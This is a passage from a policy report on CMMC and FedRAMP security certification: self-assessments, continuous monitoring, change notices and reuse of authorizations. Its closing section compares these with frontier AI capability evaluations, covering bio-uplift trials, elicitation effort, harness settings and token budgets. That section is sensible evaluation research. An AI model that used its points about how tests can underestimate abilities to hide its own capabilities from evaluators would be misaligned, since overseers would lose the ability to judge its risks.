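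On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit unanimously overturned that ruling. It held that whistleblowers are not officers because they do not occupy "continuing positions", according to Crowell & Moring's *Next Stop, Supreme Court?* (2026). Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected the challenge, as Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes.

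The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back for the district court to consider two other parts of the Constitution, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Opponents argue that a private person who sues in the government's name takes over some of the president's executive power.

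Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists further cases in the Third and Fifth Circuits. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, the Third Circuit heard arguments in March 2026 over a $1.64 billion award, and three Supreme Court justices have encouraged challenges to the qui tam provisions. The Court needs four votes to take a case (ArentFox Schiff, *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov*).

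For now, whistleblowers can still sue. If they lose that right, the Justice Department could keep bringing its own cases, but insiders would have less reason to report their employers, and the chance of catching a false score would probably fall.

### When the backstop becomes the main check

Without the July 2026 suspension, the machine shop would eventually have had to deceive an assessor who could watch an employee log in. For most companies, the main outside pressure to report honestly is now the threat of a lawsuit. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned on Mondaq that the Justice Department could extend its cases to false CMMC self-assessments.

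The suspension should not protect a contractor from liability for a false score, because Level 2 work still requires a qualifying one. A contractor might argue that the Pentagon cannot care much about security if it has stopped sending assessors, but declining to check is different from knowing about a violation and paying anyway. Investigators will have less to start from, however, because a self-assessment does not show the Pentagon which requirements the company claims to meet.

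Random government inspections could make up for some of the lost deterrence. If DIBCAC inspected 5 percent of contractors each year, a company would have about a 14 percent chance of being inspected over three years. Assuming every inspection exposed a false score, a penalty of about $1.05 million would cancel the machine shop's $150,000 saving. That is two and a half times what Swiss Automation paid but well below the Act's maximum for a $1 million contract. The Pentagon would need many more inspectors and the Justice Department would have to demand larger settlements from small companies, but Congress would not have to raise the penalties.

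## Checks after the first approval: continuous monitoring and significant changes

A security approval describes a network at the time of the assessment. Suppose the machine shop earns a perfect score in March. In May its IT contractor leaves, and nobody closes his administrator account. In July a researcher publishes details of a flaw in the shop's firewall. In September the owner installs software that lets him view drawings from home using only a password. The shop now has three weaknesses that no assessor could have found in March, but its certificate is valid for another two and a half years.

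Cloud services usually change much faster than a machine shop's network, so FedRAMP requires providers to keep supplying evidence after they are certified. FedRAMP is replacing its monitoring rules, and in late 2026 many services are still moving to the new ones.

### From monthly scans to constant checks

In the older cycle, a provider scans its operating systems, databases, web applications and settings, and shares the results and an updated remediation plan at least once a month. It also shares an independent assessor's scans at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) combines this reporting with annual assessments, control over changes and incident response.

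Monthly scanning can leave a serious flaw undetected for weeks. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issues binding security directives to civilian agencies, ordered them to fix flaws according to risk. FedRAMP (2026) concluded that monthly scanning was "insufficient" and moved up the deadline for replacing it from June 1, 2027, to December 7, 2026. Providers that miss the new deadline can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke it.

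FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends a maximum time between checks for each certification class, from Class A for low-risk pilots to Class D for the most sensitive systems.

| What the provider checks | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of similar machines | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Everything likely to drift from its intended state | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
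| Everything else | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |

Providers also have to verify that their machines are working as intended, and some of the deadlines for this are binding. Under the newer 20x route, a Class B provider must do it every seven days and a Class C provider every three. Under the older Rev5 route, Class C and D providers must do it only once a month. A Class D Rev5 service, which holds an agency's most sensitive data, can therefore go about ten times as long between these checks as a Class C 20x service.

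### Deadlines for flaws and incidents

How quickly a provider should deal with a flaw depends on how much it could harm agencies, whether an attacker could reach it from the internet and how likely it is to be exploited. The provider rates the potential harm from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning a debilitating effect on more than one agency. For an exploitable flaw rated 5 that attackers can reach from the internet, FedRAMP recommends action within four days at Classes A and B, two days at Class C and 12 hours at Class D.

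The provider can meet the deadline by making the flaw less dangerous, for example by blocking access from the internet, and then repair it later. This is sensible because blocking access is often much quicker than a repair. But the provider also decides how to rate the harm the flaw could do, and it has a reason to underestimate it because a lower rating allows more time. A Class C provider that rates such a flaw 3 instead of 5 has 16 days to act instead of two.

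FedRAMP has given providers less reason to delay when handling incidents. Its *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) requires a provider that does not promptly rate an incident to treat it as a 5. The older *Incident Communications Procedures* gave every provider one hour to report. The new rules give a Class D provider 15 minutes to report a serious incident, a Class C provider one hour and a Class B provider six hours. They become mandatory for existing services on January 1, 2027, although Rev5 providers have a grace period until June 1.

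These deadlines apply only to incidents that affect, or probably affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. If the cloud service behind the flood-warning system went down but nobody read or altered the data, the provider would not have to report the outage under these rules. The agency would presumably notice the outage but might not learn its cause.

### When a provider does not comply

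FedRAMP usually asks for a corrective action plan before it revokes a certification. For example, a provider without proper incident procedures gets three months to set them up. Since July 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has shown which services are in remediation or have a corrective action plan (FedRAMP, 2026).

FedRAMP has also begun to enforce a requirement that providers answer their email. In 2025, its messages about an emergency directive on Cisco devices failed to reach providers that had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now tests the inboxes every quarter. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded to the July 2026 test and 10 did not, even after several reminders and attempts to reach them through their agency customers. Seven of the 10 were Class C services.

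FedRAMP gave these providers until August 4 to submit a corrective action plan or lose their certification the next day. It did not publicly name providers that had merely answered late, but it told all agencies about the problem. This was the first test with immediate consequences, and 99 percent of services passed.

### From asking permission to giving notice

NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", and FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* adopts this definition. Under the older process, a provider had to ask the government for permission before making such a change.

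FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this requirement one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. A company with thousands of commercial customers will not want to hold back an improvement while an agency considers it. If the company builds a separate version for the government, the agency may get improvements later than other customers, including improvements to security.

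In February 2026 FedRAMP began letting Rev5 providers notify their customers instead, and hoped most would switch by the end of the year. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) makes notification mandatory for existing services from January 1, 2027, with a grace period for Rev5 providers until June 1. It has applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026. The provider sorts each change into one of four types.

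| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Installing ordinary security patches | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Replacing a scanning tool with a similar one | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data center | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again after finishing and after verifying the change |
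| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |

In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change first and send the notices afterward. FedRAMP can still require a provider under a corrective action plan or another agreement to get approval in advance. Otherwise, an agency using the service has about six weeks after the first notice of a transformative change to ask questions, add its own safeguards or stop using the service.

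### Adding an AI feature

Suppose a company runs a Class C document storage service and wants to add a button that summarizes documents using another company's AI model. The other company would receive the text of federal documents. The service would stay in Class C, so it would not need a new assessment for a change of class. But the change is transformative, because FedRAMP's examples of transformative changes include new AI capabilities that send federal data to a new third-party service.

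If the provider wants to start work on May 3, 2027, its schedule could look like this:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Notify customers of the initial plan and likely security effects | By March 22 |
| Notify customers of the final plan | By April 19 |
| Start the change | May 3 |
| Finish the change | May 14 |
| Tell customers that it is finished | By May 21 |
| Finish verifying that the feature is secure | May 21 |
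| Send customers the results and any new risks | By May 28 |
| Publish updated user guides | By June 29 |

The notice must include the provider's analysis of the effect on security and the name of the person who approved the change. If some of the security decisions need human judgment, FedRAMP recommends that the provider have an outside assessor review them before work starts. An agency could use the six weeks to find out whether the AI company keeps the documents or trains its models on them.

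If the service already had an approved summarizer, adding another model to it would be an adaptive change, provided that no federal data went to a new service. Customers might hear about it ten business days after it was finished. The two changes could look identical to someone using the button, but only the first sends documents to a new company.

The provider decides which type applies, and it would avoid a six-week wait by calling the summarizer adaptive. It must explain its choice in the notice and keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. An agency could therefore challenge the choice, though perhaps only after the documents had left. If the provider wrongly calls a change routine, the error is harder to catch because customers get no notice.

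For most changes, giving notice still seems better than asking permission, since waiting for approval can delay security fixes. The case for notice is weaker for a change like the summarizer, because an agency can't take back documents that another company has already copied, even if it undoes the update.

### From written descriptions to measurements

Under Rev5, providers mainly describe their safeguards in writing. FedRAMP called the result an assessment at one point in time, "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". 20x instead uses Key Security Indicators, for which the provider supplies measurements of how well its safeguards work. For example, a Rev5 provider might write that all its staff use multifactor login, while a 20x provider could run a daily program that lists any account needing only a password. FedRAMP expects providers to use automation to keep their evidence up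 to date as their services change, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*.

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and covered services at the old Low level. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete applications. FedRAMP granted the first authorizations in late July, within two months of opening for submissions. But it had finished reviewing only 13 applications when the pilot ended. Demand was higher than FedRAMP expected, and a government shutdown then delayed the remaining reviews. The applications ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing".

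MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP restricted entry to the second pilot and aimed for 10 authorizations at the old Moderate level. By November 2026, 26 services held pilot certifications (coincidentally the same as the number of applications to the first pilot). FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* lists 12 in Class B and 14, including ChatGPT, in Class C.

These numbers overstate how established 20x is, because the final rules are stricter than the pilot rules. By early November, only eight services had met the final rules, seven in Class A and one, from the AI company Perplexity, in Class C. Nearly 100 products had begun the process. FedRAMP has dropped the 12-month limit on pilot certifications, but providers must show each quarter that they are moving toward the full rules or risk losing their certification.

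FedRAMP's approvals have become much faster, and most of the gain must have come from changes to the older process rather than from 20x. In mid-2024 an authorization took more than a year on average, and FedRAMP (2025) says some took nearly two. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, reported that the time had fallen to about five weeks by August 2025 (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP had completed a record 114 authorizations that fiscal year by July, but only four services had come through 20x.

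### What assessors still do

From January 2027, the yearly independent assessment must cover every Key Security Indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). Providers must also follow more than 150 other rules.

The assessor's most important job may be to check the measurements, because they come from the provider. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* quotes FedRAMP describing the metrics as "supplied by the cloud service provider". If the provider's program lists only the accounts in its main directory, it could report that everyone uses multifactor login and miss an administrator's account on a firewall. An assessor who reads only the program's output will miss that account too.

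FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that assessors would have to stop checking controls one by one against a minimum standard and start judging the provider's security decisions, which takes more skill than confirming that a document exists. Providers must also verify anything that is not a machine at least every three months, and software can do only part of that work. For example, it can record that employees finished a training course, but not whether they would recognize an attack.

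### CMMC's three-year gap

Over three years, a 20x Class C provider must verify its machines at least 365 times and have three independent assessments. While the suspension lasts, a CMMC Level 2 contractor assesses itself once over the same three years and affirms its compliance every year. The 110 requirements oblige the contractor to scan its own network, but it does not have to send the results to the Pentagon.

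The shop's three new weaknesses could therefore last until the next affirmation in March, or longer if the official signs it without a recent check of the network.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, criticized this kind of assessment at a conference on September 9, 2026. She said compliance is "a point-in-time check of where are you right now", whereas cybersecurity has to be continuous and keep up with the threat. Harper reported that the Pentagon wants to move away from such assessments.

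Davies is right that a certificate becomes less reliable as it ages, but this is equally true of the self-assessments that the Pentagon kept. Adding checks between assessments would have been a better response to her criticism.

FedRAMP's system would be hard to copy in full. Providers in the first pilot had to involve their engineering teams heavily, and a machine shop may have only one outside IT contractor. The shop could probably manage a smaller version, such as an automatic monthly report on unused accounts, missing updates and logins without a second factor. Such a report could have revealed all three of the shop's weaknesses within about a month, if it covered the firewall and the owner's new software.

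### Does automated monitoring measure security?

FedRAMP's experience suggests that monitoring tends to focus on what is easy to measure. Its older guidance concentrated on publicly catalogued software flaws, which scanners can find, and left most other weaknesses unaddressed. The new rules define a vulnerability much more broadly, and even an outdated description of a safeguard counts as one. But a provider will still find it easier to count unpatched servers than to discover that its staff approve every login request that appears on their phones.

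A scan for software flaws would not have found the neglected inboxes. These providers had passed FedRAMP's assessments, but FedRAMP could not reach them in an emergency. FedRAMP now checks for this problem by emailing providers and waiting for an answer. Similar direct tests, such as an unannounced incident exercise, could show whether other safeguards work in practice.

Automated checks are still better than a yearly document review at catching ordinary failures, such as an open account or a missing update. It is less clear whether a service with good indicators is safer overall. FedRAMP could study this by comparing the indicators with penetration test results, but it would need more services than the few that have met the full 20x rules. Incident reports would be a less reliable comparison, because a provider that detects intruders better may report more incidents.

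The evidence also has to reach someone who will act on it. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires providers to send customers a quarterly report on security changes, incidents, and any flaws they have decided to accept. Agencies must review every report. These rules become mandatory for existing 20x services on January 1, 2027, and for existing Rev5 services on April 2, with a grace period until October 1.

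An agency with 50 cloud services would get 200 reports a year. FedRAMP asks providers to spread out their reports because hundreds arriving in the same week would overwhelm agencies. However, the monitoring rules set no penalty for an agency that doesn't read them. Class C and D providers must also hold a quarterly meeting for their customers, and FedRAMP could use attendance as a rough measure of how many agencies are paying attention.

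Agencies can share some of this work. Each provider must give all its customers an anonymous summary of the questions it received about a report and the answers it gave. If one agency's specialist asks where the document summarizer sends its data, every other agency using the service can read the reply.

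## Reusing one security authorization across agencies and contractors

FedRAMP saves the most by letting one agency use a security assessment that another agency, or FedRAMP itself, has already reviewed. Defense contractors can rely on the same assessments when they store drawings in a cloud. Agencies can also share the answers to each other's questions, but these are a small part of what FedRAMP lets them share.

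### What reuse saves

Suppose that ten agencies want the same document storage service. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that one cloud provider put the cost of its outside assessor at about $367,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) estimated that it spent about $380,000 each time it sponsored a service, which means being the first agency to review and authorize it. At those prices, the total would be about $7.5 million if all ten agencies started from nothing. If nine of them reused the first agency's work and each spent $50,000 (a guess) on a smaller review, the total would be about $1.2 million.

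The saving from reuse is uncertain. Sponsors' cost estimates ranged from $12,000 to $706,000, partly because agencies counted different things. The Department of Labor did not track its costs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies carry out policy, has since told agencies to report what they spend.

### The presumption of adequacy

Agencies save this money only if they rely on someone else's assessment. Congress pushed them to do so in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must check whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorization before starting its own, and must use the existing assessment as far as practicable. The law presumes that this assessment is adequate, so an agency must justify repeating the work.

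The agency can do this if its head finds a "demonstrable need" for more security than FedRAMP requires, or if the agency concludes that the existing material is "wholly or substantially deficient". In the second case, it must record its reasons in the new authorization package.

OMB memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), sets out how agencies should apply the presumption. The presumption covers only uses at or below the risk level at which FedRAMP authorized the service, so an assessment at Moderate is not presumed adequate for a High system. It also lasts only while the provider keeps up continuous monitoring.

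The statutory presumption expires on December 23, 2027, unless Congress renews it. FedRAMP intends to keep its new rules stable for about a year beyond that, through the end of 2028, according to MeriTalk. If the presumption expires, OMB could still tell agencies to reuse assessments, but an agency that refused would no longer be going against a presumption set in law.

### What a second agency still decides

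Suppose one agency uses the storage service for draft reports. The agency that runs the flood-warning system now wants to keep its evacuation plans there, including the addresses of residents who cannot leave without help.

The agency can ask the provider to explain anything unclear in the existing assessment. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules for agencies, it may demand extra material, or insist on a 20x certification instead of a Rev5 one, only if its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The flood agency might have such a need if the plans had to stay available during a hurricane that knocked out the provider's nearest data center.

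The flood agency must also make its own authorization decision. The assessment covers how the provider protects the service, but not whether the flood agency should store residents' addresses there or how it will configure the service. The first agency might let its staff share files through public links, which does little harm when the files are reports it is about to publish. The same setting at the flood agency could expose the residents' addresses. FedRAMP therefore requires each agency to review the provider's configuration guide and adjust the relevant settings itself.

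The law leaves every agency responsible for its own information security, no matter who assessed the service first. Young therefore has FedRAMP's director decide how much risk is acceptable in a service that carries a FedRAMP authorization, and the agency's official decide how much is acceptable for the agency.

### How often agencies reuse authorizations

In April 2023 the 24 major federal agencies held 1,478 FedRAMP authorizations, up from 390 in June 2017, according to GAO. Only 300 services had been through the program, so at least 1,178 of those authorizations must have been repeat uses. The Department of Health and Human Services estimated that sponsoring a service at departmental level cost an average of $69,000. At that price, doing a full review each time would have cost about $81 million more, minus whatever the agencies spent on their smaller reviews.

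Some agencies reused far more than others. Six of them had at least 100 authorizations each, while 13 had fewer than 50.

The differences between services are even larger. There were 502 authorized services by the first half of 2026, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*. The table shows a few of the counts FedRAMP published on its marketplace in May 2026.

| Service | Authorizations | Reuses |
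|---|---|---|
| Box, file storage | 51 | 56 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon for Government, protection against intruders | 36 | 89 |
| PagerDuty, alerts for technical staff | 1 | 64 |
| Microsoft 365 GCC High | 3 | 8 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | 1 | 0 |

Many other services had one authorization and no reuses, often because they were new or served a narrow purpose. PagerDuty's 64 reuses probably come mostly from other cloud services that depend on it, since OMB also lets a provider build on an assessed service without having it assessed again.

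### Why agencies repeat work

None of these counts measures how often an agency reused an authorization but asked for much of the evidence again. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* reports that several audits have faulted agencies for following their old processes. In *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification*, a memo of July 28, 2026, VA told providers to be ready to supply security and privacy documents after winning a contract, beginning with a security assessment report, and warned that it might need more later. FedRAMP may already hold some of this material, but agencies also have legitimate questions about privacy that a security assessment does not cover.

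The official who authorizes a service has an incentive to ask for too much documentation, because the official will share the blame if an intruder gets in, while the provider bears much of the cost of producing another document. Prime contractors have a similar reason to demand Level 2 from suppliers that do not need it.

Reuse also gives each agency a reason to wait for another to do the first review. Four providers told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor because agencies that wanted to use a service did not want to pay for that review. VA estimated that it spent about $10 million sponsoring 27 services between 2020 and 2022. An industry coalition quoted by FedRAMP said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the services they used and also relied on others for the continuing checks. As a result, a few overburdened security teams had to approve changes, which delayed new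 features for the whole government.

M-24-15 addresses this problem by letting FedRAMP's director authorize a service that has no agency sponsor. This spreads the cost across the government, but no agency with its own data at stake has examined the service first.

Nine agencies also reported in early fiscal year 2023 that they were using cloud services without a FedRAMP authorization. VA and the Treasury told GAO that some of their services met specialized needs or were older than FedRAMP. These services had no FedRAMP assessment for other agencies to reuse.

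### "Equivalent" clouds for defense contractors

DFARS 252.204-7012 requires a defense contractor that stores drawings in the cloud to use a provider that meets FedRAMP's Moderate standard or its equivalent. What counted as equivalent was unclear for a long time. Secureframe, a compliance vendor, says that many contractors accepted a provider's word or a questionnaire as proof.

The Pentagon issued a definition on December 21, 2023, according to Ankura's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors*. Crowell's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024) describes two ways for a service to qualify. It can hold a FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or High, or a third-party assessor can confirm that it meets the entire Moderate baseline.

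An equivalent service cannot have any open findings from that assessment. NDIA's *DFARS 7012 FedRAMP Equivalency*, a set of slides on the memo, explains that the service may use a remediation plan only for flaws found later, during continuous monitoring. Which of three standards applies to the machine shop's drawings depends on where the shop keeps them.

| Where the shop keeps its drawings | Who checks the safeguards | What may be unmet at the start |
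|---|---|---|
| Its own server | The shop itself, during the CMMC suspension | Up to 22 minor requirements, for 180 days |
| A FedRAMP-authorized cloud | A 3PAO, then government reviewers | Whatever the authorizing official accepts |
| An equivalent cloud | A 3PAO | Nothing |

The strict rule has a reasonable purpose, because no government official weighs the remaining risks of an equivalent service, and a contractor that wants cheap storage is a poor substitute. But requiring a perfect result on one day is a crude way to replace that official's judgment. A service fails if the assessor finds a minor flaw, but if the provider finds the same flaw a day after passing, it can put the flaw in a plan. A provider could also delay the final report until it had fixed everything, which would improve its security but show little about how quickly it normally fixes things. Letting a Pentagon official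 accept minor findings for a fixed period would be more sensible.

The rule does not seem to have changed, since the website of the Pentagon's chief information officer still listed the equivalency memo in July 2026. But FedRAMP has replaced Moderate with Class C, so a contractor whose contract clause still refers to Moderate would be wise to get its contracting officer's written agreement before relying on a new 20x certification.

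### A machine shop moves its drawings to a cloud

The 30-person machine shop first looks for its cloud provider on FedRAMP's marketplace. If the service is authorized at Moderate or above, the Pentagon accepts it as is. National Law Review's *Department of Defense Clarifies FedRAMP Equivalency Standard* calls this "a powerful incentive" to choose an authorized service.

The shop has to find the listing for the exact service it plans to buy. Databricks, for example, has separate listings for its product on Microsoft's commercial cloud and on Amazon's government cloud. An authorization for one version does not cover an ordinary commercial subscription to another.

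If the service is not listed, the shop needs the provider's "body of evidence": the security plan, the assessment plan, the 3PAO's report and the plan for any flaws found since. The shop must also make sure the provider will support the clause's requirements on reporting incidents and preserving evidence. A provider with few defense customers may refuse to pay for an assessment, and the shop could hardly afford one itself. One 3PAO bill reported to GAO was $367,000, which is more than the estimated cost of putting all of a small business's own missing safeguards in place.

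The shop can use the provider's assessment only for the provider's share of the work, whichever service it chooses. The shop and the provider might divide the work as follows.

| Safeguard | What the provider's assessment can cover | What the shop must still do and assess |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login | The service can require a second factor | Turn it on for every account, including the owner's |
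| Closing accounts | A closed account no longer works | Close the former IT contractor's account |
| Encryption | Drawings on the provider's machines | Copies on office computers and USB sticks |
| Physical security | Guards and locks at the data center | Visitors to the shop and printed drawings |
| Logs | The service records who opened each file | Read the records and act on them |

If the shop never turned on multifactor login, it would score that requirement as unmet, even if its cloud service had a perfect assessment.

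In a third-party CMMC assessment, a C3PAO would also review the body of evidence for an equivalent service, according to *FedRAMP Equivalency* by Lazarus Alliance, which sells such assessments. While the suspension lasts, the shop must usually judge this evidence itself, and its owner may be unable to tell whether a 3PAO's report of several hundred pages is any good.

Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo* warns that the contractor, not the provider, carries the risk if an equivalent cloud service turns out not to comply. The Pentagon wanted to end the "finger-pointing" that used to follow a security failure, Federal News Network's *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers* reported. Making one party answerable does that, but a small contractor has little power over a large cloud company. It can protect itself by requiring the provider to report lapses promptly and by keeping the evidence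 it relied on. ILC Dover paid to settle allegations that included using an unsuitable cloud.

### How one poor assessment spreads

An assessment is safe to reuse only if it still describes the service the second customer will get. If the provider has since connected the service to an outside AI company, last year's report could be misleading. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace has shown which third-party services each cloud service depends on and whether they are certified, so an agency can at least see where its documents might go.

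The evidence also has to stay current after an agency makes its decision. In an audit, DoD OIG (2023) pressed the Air Force to re-evaluate cloud authorizations. The agency that runs the Pentagon's networks agreed to keep working with FedRAMP so that providers would fix vulnerabilities or document that someone had accepted the risk.

If the first assessment was poor, every later user inherits its mistakes. FedRAMP approved GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts, which affected defense contractors that rely on the service as well as the agencies in the marketplace count. Assessment work is also concentrated in a few firms. Coalfire's *RAMPcon Insights* uses marketplace data to link Coalfire, itself an assessor, to 5,950 of 11,738 uses of authorization packages. Coalfire presents this 50.7 percent share as a strength, and popular services may simply have chosen a good assessor. But if Coalfire's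 staff regularly overlooked one kind of flaw, about half of all reuse could be affected.

Suppose any assessor has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular serious flaw. If 50 agencies each hired its own assessor, about 40 would find the flaw, and the provider would probably fix it for everyone. If all 50 relied on one assessment, there would be a 20 percent chance that none of them knew about it.

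This is a reason to spend part of the savings on a better first check. A second independent assessment would cut the chance of missing the flaw to 4 percent and still cost far less than 50 assessments. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because two assessors using the same checklist tend to miss the same things. Having a team try to break into the service would add more than a second assessment. M-24-15 allows such tests at any time and suggests that several agencies jointly authorize the most widely reused services. FedRAMP could make both the tests and joint authorization routine once a service passes a certain number of users.

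## Whether certifying controls resembles testing what an AI model can do

CMMC and FedRAMP both depend on an assessor being able to find out whether a safeguard is in place. Tests of frontier AI models are often capability evaluations, which examine what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause serious harm. If capability evaluations differ too much from checks on safeguards, a government that copied the two programs would issue certificates that meant less than they seemed to.

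### The argument for copying the design

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should verify what AI developers claim about safety and security. Publishing everything can't replace this, the paper argues, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It adds that other industries have had poor results from companies "checking their own homework". The Pentagon had similar reasons for wanting outside assessors, since contractors can't publish their security plans without helping intruders.

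Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more auditing, but they warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

The comparison with CMMC is tempting. If an accredited outsider can certify that a contractor meets 110 requirements, perhaps another could certify that a model is safe to release. This would work if four things were as true of AI models as they are of most security controls:

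- Someone can write down the requirement before the test.
- An assessor can observe whether the thing in question is there.
- Two competent assessors would reach the same result.
- What they tested stays the same afterward.

### Two questions compared

Multifactor login fits this description well. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide* states the requirement in one sentence and divides it into the four objectives described earlier. An assessor who tries to log in with only a password learns within seconds whether the safeguard works for that account.

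It is much harder to find out whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came closer than most by running a trial in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

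Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. This offers little reassurance, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a standard calculation, it would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

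In the table, a pass on the pathogen question means that the tests found no dangerous amount of help.

| | Is multifactor login enforced? | Could this model help a novice make a pathogen? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Account lists, settings, interviews and attempted logins | Written questions, plans graded by experts, and laboratory trials with safer stand-ins |
| How a wrong pass could happen | The assessor overlooks an account | The testers use poor prompts, too little computing power or too few participants |
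| How a wrong fail could happen | The assessor misreads a setting | The model answers written questions well, but novices can't do the laboratory work |
| What a pass means | The safeguard worked for the accounts checked that day | These people, using these models in this way, gained no dangerous advantage that the trial could detect |

The trial ended in August 2025, so it is also only indirect evidence about the models of late 2026.

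### Can anyone write the requirement in advance?

A rule against models that "help a novice make a pathogen" would have to define how much help, for which novices and compared with what, and these choices can decide the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

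This result is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a novice can get a good answer from a model and still contaminate the cells. But if a developer had promised to act if its model made novices much better at biology, the model would have crossed that threshold in this study and probably not in the laboratory trial.

Developers have also used other measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and lists no such trial for the other six developers it examined.

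A government could choose one of these measures and set a limit before testing began. It would be harder to know whether that limit marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. CMMC has a milder version of this problem, since its scoring weights also rest on expert judgment.

Some CMMC requirements are also vague. The Pentagon's guide says security settings must be the most restrictive ones "appropriate for the system", which an assessor can apply only by using judgment.

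AI rules would need particular care with elicitation, the effort that testers spend to bring out a model's full ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point. The developer had promised to use better prompts, further training and software tools to avoid underestimating its models, but had not explained why this effort would match what an attacker could do. A rule that specified the attacker's skills, budget and time would be much easier for an assessor to check than a general promise of effort.

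### Does a failed test show that the ability is missing?

If the owner's account accepts a password alone, the assessor has found a missing control. A model's failure on a task is less conclusive, because it shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and limits used in the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's abilities that leaves out these details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

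ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model plays through a harness, the software that connects it to the game and controls what it can remember. In July 2026 OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly.

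Testers can also miss an ability by stopping too soon. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best models could complete longer cybersecurity tasks when given a larger budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours, and with 50 million tokens, they did so on tasks that would take about 14 hours.

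A low token limit hurts performance most on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter for safety. One simulated attack on a network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

A model may also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network.

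On a healthcare test, every model AISI examined stopped improving within its usual budget. Evaluators can therefore sometimes show that a score has leveled off, which makes a failure stronger evidence that the model can't do the task. But a better harness or a more skilled user might still raise the score. In the computer-based biology study, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so a practiced user could probably have gotten better results.

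### How much a clean result is worth

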